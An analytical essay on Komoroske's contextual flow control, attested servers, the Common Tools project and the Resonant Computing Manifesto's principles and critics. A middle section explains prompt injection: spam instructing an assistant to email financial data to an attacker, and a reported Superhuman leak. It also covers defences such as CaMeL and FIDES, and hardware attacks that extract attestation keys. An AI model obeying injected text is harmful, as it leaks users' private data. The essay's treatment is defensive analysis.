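Komoroske shares the ideals of the "local-first" movement, whose software keeps data on people's own devices, but he prefers an attested server. Devices that make changes separately are hard to keep consistent, and a home server is useless when switched off. An attested server is always available, and several people can work through it because each can check what it is running. Keeping the photos on a laptop also wouldn't stop the stranger's organiser from sending them out. But local-first software doesn't require trusting a distant machine's hardware, and someone who mainly wants to keep companies away from their data might reasonably choose it.

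### Who writes the policy

Komoroske calls his replacement contextual flow control. He told Shipper in July 2025 that it was "still very fuzzy", but Bits and Bobs' *New laws of physics for software* (2024) outlines it. The system combines flow tracking with contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy as information flowing in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. *Context Reasoner* (2025) lists the five things that define a flow: the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the condition under which it moves. A hospital may send anonymised records to researchers if patients consent, but it breaks the norm if it sends the same records to an employer.

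Komoroske compares his system to type checking, in which a compiler rejects a program that, for example, multiplies a name by a date. Software that could send data against the user's wishes would fail to compile, and a language model could keep revising it until it passed.

Komoroske summarises contextual integrity as "My data is used in line with my interest and intent", which is narrower than Nissenbaum's idea. In her account, the norms for sharing data come from the social setting, so a tax office may properly receive figures that a taxpayer would rather hide. If the photos' owner alone wrote the policy, it could match his intentions exactly and still expose his cousin.

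Somebody also has to write the rules that the compiler enforces. Tschantz and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems*, reported progress on enforcing norms but found that more work was needed on how contexts form and what determines their purposes. Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025), in *Contextual Agent Security*, point out that whether an agent should delete an email depends on the email's contents, the user's goal and whether the account is for work. They propose generating a policy for each task with a language model, which again relies to some extent on a model's judgment. Few people will write policies for thousands of photos. Most would accept the defaults, and whoever set those would have much of the power Komoroske wants users to have.

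### Text that works like code

Language models make the iron triangle harder to escape, because a model may treat any text it reads as an instruction. Prompt injection exploits this weakness. In Komoroske's example, an assistant reads a spam message containing an instruction to email the user's financial data to an attacker, and follows it. Programmers dealt with a similar weakness in databases by separating commands from data, but databases use a strict grammar and ordinary language has nothing comparable. Willison (2026) recorded a real case in which an injection made the email assistant Superhuman leak a user's mail when the assistant was asked to summarise it.

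In his July 2025 notes, Komoroske says there is no solution as long as models "call the shots", no matter how good they get. No fixed filter can anticipate everything a person might write, and a model that reads hostile text can always misjudge it. He thinks a low failure rate isn't enough, because nobody can get data back once it has left.

That is a very high standard, and it seems at odds with Komoroske's own description of perfection as a smuggled infinity. People fall for fraudulent emails too, but banks still serve them because spending limits and refunds contain the damage. A model that is hard enough to trick might be good enough for booking a restaurant. The case for limits outside the model is much stronger when an agent has access to years of private mail. Microsoft likewise argues that security can't depend solely on measures that work only with some probability.

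In early 2026, many enthusiasts connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to their files and accounts without waiting for such limits. In *Bits and Bobs 2/2/26*, Komoroske (2026) called it the most interesting thing in AI since ChatGPT and "catastrophically insecure". Some users ran it inside a virtual machine, a sealed-off computer simulated in software, but he points out that this gives little protection if they then give the agent all their sensitive data.

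His preferred alternative puts ordinary software in control and gives models limited jobs. CaMeL, a system along these lines from Google DeepMind and academic colleagues, splits an agent between two models, as Willison proposed in 2023. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads untrusted text but can't use any tools. Untrusted text therefore can't change the plan, but it can still change details in it. If the user wants a document sent to an address in some meeting notes, an attacker who has edited the notes can supply the address. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL guards against this by tagging every value with where it came from and who may read it, then checking the tags before each action.

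Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks such as handling mail and bank payments, with attacks planted in the data. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft reported that their system, FIDES, could complete a broad range of AgentDojo tasks while enforcing its security guarantees. Microsoft has since added the approach to its toolkit for building agents and, experimentally, to GitHub's Copilot coding agent, where it doesn't yet cover every tool.

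Later work builds on these systems. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents working together and expects fewer tasks to fail because of the defence as models get better at planning. Better models may therefore make the defence more practical, even if they can't replace it. *CaMeLoT* checks a plan before running it, though *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) warns that CaMeL's use of Python makes strong guarantees difficult. Columbia University DAPLab's *Data Flow Control* comes closest to Komoroske's policies. It argues that data systems should enforce the rules themselves, so that each agent doesn't have to.

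These systems are the best evidence that his design could work. But CaMeL and FIDES were tested on a benchmark with known tools and policies written by researchers, which is a much easier case than an unknown developer's program with access to someone's entire archive.

### How much attestation proves

According to the essay, attestation gives "mathematical proof" of what software is running. The mathematics shows only that someone with a particular secret key signed a statement. This is good evidence about the software only if the key has stayed inside a genuine chip and the chip has reported accurately.

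In autumn 2025, academic researchers showed that these conditions can fail. They put inexpensive hardware between a server's processor and its memory and used it to defeat protections in Intel and AMD chips. Some of them extracted attestation keys, which would let a compromised machine pass as a secure one. Intel and AMD replied that they don't design these protections to withstand physical attacks of this kind. A few months earlier, Komoroske had told Shipper that even someone with physical access to the machine couldn't look inside.

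The attacks require access to the hardware. Most hackers don't have it, but a cloud company's technicians do, and they are among the people the photo owner wanted to keep out. Unmitigated Risk (2026), a blog whose author supports confidential computing, adds that the technology's record of vulnerabilities grows every year and that the infrastructure for attestation doesn't work at scale. The same blog's *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* argues that the attacks show there is now "a boundary worth attacking, measuring, and improving". This is a fair defence, since an ordinary cloud server has no such boundary. The messaging service Signal has used the technology since 2017 to find which of a user's contacts are also on Signal. For the photo owner, confidential computing would reduce the number of people who could look and make looking harder, which is well worth having but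 falls short of proof.

Attestation also can't show that the runtime is free of bugs, and if everybody shared one runtime, a flaw in it would expose them all. In *Bits and Bobs 5/26/26*, Komoroske (2026) compares the general problem to many people sheltering in one fortress. They benefit from its well-tested walls, but a breach is "chaos", and he likens AI that finds software flaws to a powerful new siege weapon.

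### What Common Tools has released

Common Tools is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a public purpose. Its directors can weigh that purpose against profit, but the charter doesn't guarantee how they will choose. OpenAI's commercial arm now has the same legal form, so the form alone can't resolve Komoroske's worry about corporate incentives.

In July 2025, Every described the company's product as a "coactive fabric" for people and AI and said the idea was still coming into focus. The company now has a public code repository. According to Vibe Index's *pattern-dev*, developers can use it to build "patterns", small modules that transform data and display the results. Playbooks lists further tools for testing and deploying them. Neither directory mentions attestation or policies attached to data, which the security argument depends on. skills.sh's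 *pattern-debug* (2026) lists only 37 GitHub stars for the project.

The directories distribute these tools as "skills", packages of instructions for AI coding assistants. In his February 2026 notes, Komoroske wrote that using a stranger's skill is fundamentally dangerous and that a "secure fabric" to contain such skills was missing. By November he was calling the project Common Fabric. The tools for building small programs exist, but the company has not yet publicly shown that its system can run a stranger's program safely on private data. Komoroske stands to profit if people accept that the browser's isolation rule is the root of the problem. His evidence for that claim is weaker than the evidence that flow controls can make AI agents safer.

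## The Resonant Computing Manifesto

Common Tools can build software on Komoroske's principles, but it can't make other companies follow them. During 2025 he also gathered allies. In *Grok’s "Digital Undressing" Crisis and a Manifesto to Build a Better Internet* (2026), an episode of The Atlantic's podcast Galaxy Brain, Masnick recalls that Komoroske kept having the same conversation with different people and decided to put them all in one group chat. They held a video call every couple of weeks for almost a year, at first with no plan to publish anything. Steven Levy's WIRED article, *It's Time to Save Silicon Valley From Itself*, links the decision to write to Silicon Valley's growing alignment with political interests. Willison's *The Resonant Computing Manifesto* (2025) quotes a passage in which Levy says the drafting began with "a casual suggestion".

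Komoroske circulated a full draft on 22 October 2025. The current text is dated 18 November, and the group launched it at a WIRED event in San Francisco in early December. Resonant Computing (2025), the manifesto's website, lists 15 drafters, including Masnick, Willison, McCord, Komoroske's co-founder Seefeld, the investor Zoe Weinberg and the writer Clay Shirky. Hundreds of people have signed the manifesto, including Tim O'Reilly, the security expert Bruce Schneier, the computer scientist Alan Kay and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig.

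### Five principles

| Principle | What it requires | Komoroske's earlier component |
|---|---|---|
| Private | People are the primary stewards of their own context | Private by design |
| Dedicated | Software works only for its user, with no hidden agenda | Human-centred |
| Plural | No single entity controls digital spaces, and people have a real choice | None |
| Adaptable | Software is open-ended and can meet each person's needs | Open-ended |
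| Prosocial | Technology helps people connect and be better neighbours | Prosocial |

Only "plural" is new as a principle, though Komoroske had already argued for it in his essay on centralised AI. It concerns who holds power over software, while the other four describe how software should treat people. A perfectly loyal assistant could satisfy those four and still not be plural if it had a monopoly. Masnick had long argued for plurality in social media, and he sits on the board of Bluesky, a social network built on an open protocol.

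The Resonant Computing Manifesto leaves out two of Komoroske's conditions, that users pay for their computing and that confidential computing protects their data. It calls for new business models without naming one, so it doesn't explain who would fund software that works only for its user.

### Resonance

The Resonant Computing Manifesto defines resonance as "the experience of encountering something that speaks to our deeper values". It takes the idea from Christopher Alexander, an architect who spent his career asking why some places make people feel alive and others deaden them. He called what the good places share the "quality without a name". The manifesto argues that software has come to resemble the deadening places because its makers had to design for an average user, and that AI can now fit software to each person.

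The manifesto contains nothing as usable as Alexander's specific advice to builders. *A Pattern Language* (1977), which he wrote with colleagues, describes 253 patterns for towns, houses and rooms. One recommends balconies at least six feet deep because people hardly use narrower ones. *The “Resonant Computing Manifesto” is not very good* (2025), a line-by-line critique, points out that this book is itself a standardised toolkit, which makes Alexander an odd person to cite against standardisation. The objection is only partly fair, since people can combine standard patterns differently in every building.

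Resonance also changes the standard for judging software. Intentional technology serves what a person would choose on reflection, whereas resonant technology leaves them "nourished, grateful, alive". Although people can state an intention before they open an app, they find out only afterwards whether it nourished them. Komoroske says on Galaxy Brain that hollow and resonant things seem much alike in the moment. He recalls that when someone at Meta told him the numbers proved that people love doom scrolling, he answered, "that's not love". His test is whether, a day or a week later, you would proudly recommend the thing to somebody you care about.

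Software can meet one standard without meeting the other. Tax software that files a return in ten minutes does what its user intends, but it would be strange to call the experience nourishing. An experience can also be resonant when the user didn't intend it. Someone who has never wished to hear the other side, for example, might still be glad a week later to have read an opposing column.

That benefit comes with more room for paternalism. A user can correct a program that has misread a stated intention, but a designer or a model has to predict what will nourish them. The feeling of being nourished is also easy to fake. Cheng's participants preferred the flattering chatbot, and someone just told they were right in a quarrel may well feel nourished. Komoroske's delay helps only if that feeling wears off, which Cheng's experiments didn't test.

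### What changed between October and November

Komoroske sent the October draft, *The Resonant Computing Manifesto* (2025), to his mailing list. It has the same argument and five headings, but the drafters substantially rewrote two of the principles.

The draft said under "private" that users "must stay in full control of their data and context". The November text calls people "primary stewards of their own context" and acknowledges that data often involves several stakeholders. On the podcast, the drafters say readers had pointed out that people often own data jointly and sometimes want to give it up in return for something. Weinberg says that none of the group are privacy maximalists and that they debated whether the real value was control. They kept "private" as the heading, the blunter word, because they wanted people to be able to judge a product by the five words.

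The concession was necessary because full control, taken literally, would let a borrower delete a loan from the bank's records. But "primary" implies other stewards, and the manifesto doesn't say who they are or who prevails in a disagreement. The new wording is also easier for a large company to accept. OpenAI, for example, could argue that ChatGPT's memory settings already make its users the primary stewards of their context.

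The draft called for "dedicated" software that holds the user's "best interest as its highest priority". The November version called for software that works "exclusively for you" and uses data in line with "your expectations". This is stricter, because a highest priority leaves room for lower ones, such as a neighbour's convenience or the developer's profit. Dropping "best interest" also leaves users to judge what is good for them, where the draft would have required software to judge it, perhaps against their wishes. But it removes a ground for objecting to some harmful products. A betting app could ruin a gambler and still meet the November wording if it used his data exactly as he expected and hid nothing from him.

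Expectations are also a weak protection because people who have grown used to tracking expect it. Komoroske seems to want data use to match both a person's interests and their expectations, since he explains the principle that way on the podcast, but the written principle includes only expectations.

The drafters also made smaller edits, replacing "users" with "us" or "people" in several places and cutting "scalable" from a promise to enable "scalable resonant ecosystems". The word had fit poorly in a manifesto against hyper-scale.

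### A family calendar

Suppose Nadia and Tom share a calendar with their teenage son, and each parent has an assistant that can read and change it. Tom likes to cycle on Saturday mornings. His assistant serves only him, so when it finds that Nadia has booked nothing for two months, it reserves every Saturday for him. A prosocial assistant would have seen that somebody must take the boy to football, and would have left half the mornings free or asked Nadia first.

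The October wording allowed the assistant to put Tom first and still consider Nadia, but the November wording allows this only if Tom himself wants to be fair. The revision therefore sharpened the conflict between "dedicated" and "prosocial", even as the drafters softened "private" to account for other people.

The son's appointment with a therapist raises a different problem because Nadia entered it, it concerns the boy, and Tom needs to know when his son is busy. All three could have claimed full control of the entry. Primary stewardship suggests that the boy should decide, and the calendar could show Tom only that the hour is taken. But working exclusively for Tom gives his assistant no reason to avoid seeking more details.

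Komoroske (2026) suggests a possible answer in *Bits and Bobs 1/12/26*, where he treats the "cozy community", such as a couple or a child's soccer team, as the basic unit instead of the individual. He writes that a person's family matters more than the person does, and that everyone who relies on a shared record has to use the same system. The calendar would then work for the whole family. This is sensible while the family agrees. If Nadia and Tom divorce, the calendar becomes evidence of who missed which pickup, and the principles don't settle whose interests it should serve.

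### The critics and the drafters' replies

Many readers found the text vague. *The "Resonant Computing Manifesto" is not very good* calls the "private" principle "word soup" and asks what controlling context means, which Komoroske has explained elsewhere but the manifesto doesn't. The same critique asks which properties would make a system prosocial, which the manifesto also leaves unanswered. Even a signatory, the writer and video maker Hank Green, joked that he would become "as prosocial as a god damned golden retriever". *On the resonant computing manifesto* (2025) complains that the document doesn't feel "lived" and urges its drafters to build something people want instead.

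Masnick answered several critics below his launch article, Techdirt's *Bring Back Innovation That Empowers, Rather Than Extracts*. When a reader said that "resonant" sounded like pseudoscience and suggested "principled computing", he replied that the group had considered around 100 names, and that "principled" implied a kind of morality more than a goal for the tools. The manifesto is presented as a humble beginning and leaves the detail to a separate list of theses about implementation and tradeoffs, which anyone can add to. That is reasonable if the theses are specific, but the line-by-line critique dismisses them as aphorisms.

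Resonance also seems hard to measure. In his January notes, Komoroske tells builders to optimise for resonance instead of engagement, and warns that if they don't specify which they want, they will drift towards the hollow one because it is easier. But he writes that below a certain scale, metrics are distracting and possibly misleading, and people can steer "by touch". This works for a tool that serves a soccer team, whose members can tell its maker what they think. Komoroske admits that larger products need metrics, but he proposes none for resonance. A company could use his own question and ask users a week later whether they would recommend the product, though managers with targets for the answers would probably find ways to raise the scores.

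Personalisation worried readers who otherwise liked the principles. The blog post *Resonant Computing* raises doubts about the models and data that personalisation depends on, and the podcast's host, Charlie Warzel, said it was the one part he had trouble with. Komoroske replied that what matters is whether software tries to manipulate a person or grows out of that person's own intentions, like something from their garden. Asked for examples, he named spreadsheets and HyperCard, an early Apple program for making linked cards of text and pictures. Both are good examples of adaptable software, but users adapt them themselves, and neither program needs any information about its users. The manifesto promises software that responds to each person's context, which requires access to that context.

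The critique's best argument is that the AI models conflict with "dedicated" and "plural". Their developers choose the training data and add safeguards, so no assistant built on them works exclusively for its user. Few organisations can afford to train a model, which conflicts with "plural", though models that anyone can download ease that problem. The conflict with "dedicated" remains, but most people wouldn't want to remove it, because that would mean dropping safeguards that stop an assistant from helping its user hurt someone. The drafters would presumably keep such safeguards, even though they violate "dedicated" as written.

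Finally, the manifesto doesn't bind the people who sign it. On the form, *Sign the Resonant Computing Manifesto*, they agree to have their name shown and to hear about ways to get involved. One of Masnick's readers compared the project with the 40-year-old free software movement, which had a manifesto too, but also produced a licence that courts can enforce. Masnick concedes that manifestos take little effort, and Komoroske told Levy he was "under no illusion" that one would solve the problem. Masnick hopes engineers and product managers will use it to argue with their employers. This is also why the drafters wrote that the people who build these products aren't evil, a sentence that lost them some signatures.

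### Technology or politics

Warzel asked the drafters about a criticism from Bluesky that frameworks like theirs ignore the root cause, which is political power. Komoroske replied that the problem is partly structural, but also comes from product managers who increase a metric without thinking about the harm. He said that it could have an effect if enough of them asked whether their product was resonant. For the structural part, he pointed to technical work, including his own security model.

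His January notes show the same preference for technical leverage. He writes that he can't put effort into a cause, however important, unless he sees a plausible way for it to produce compounding change. In another passage he imagines dangerous work, such as handling fissile material or designing software security, that requires training and perhaps regulation. A robot arm that couldn't make a dangerous movement would let people do such work safely from a distance. He doesn't argue against regulation in that passage.

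Komoroske's security model protects people only where somebody adopts it. A newcomer might do so to win customers, but a company that profits from holding everyone's data has little reason to. Laws can force such companies to change. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, for example, requires Meta to let rival messaging services connect to WhatsApp, which a better security model could not have forced it to do. Of the manifesto's principles, regulation could help most with "Plural", but the manifesto doesn't mention regulation.

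### What followed in 2026

The signatories first gathered in New York on 26 March for an evening of short talks. Ex/ante, Weinberg's venture firm, organised it with the startup investor Betaworks and a group called Analogue. Komoroske (2026) then announced an evening of "casual demos" in San Francisco on 13 May. He also joined O'Reilly for a live event, *Can We Build More-Human Technology?* On 4 November O'Reilly's company published a page on their conversation, *Resonant Computing and Common Fabric*, whose title names both the movement and Komoroske's own project.

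Resonant Computing's invitation to signatories for the New York event also listed examples of "principles in practice": the protocol behind Bluesky, the Daylight Computer, and DFOS, which is community software designed to send fewer notifications and avoid algorithmic ranking. They show that people can build products this way. But Bluesky's protocol and the Daylight Computer existed before the manifesto, so they are better evidence that its ideas were already in circulation than that it has changed what people build.

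The drafters committed themselves to "building, funding, and championing" products that embody the principles. By December 2026 they had championed several, but there was no public sign of a joint fund or a published test of any product against all five principles.
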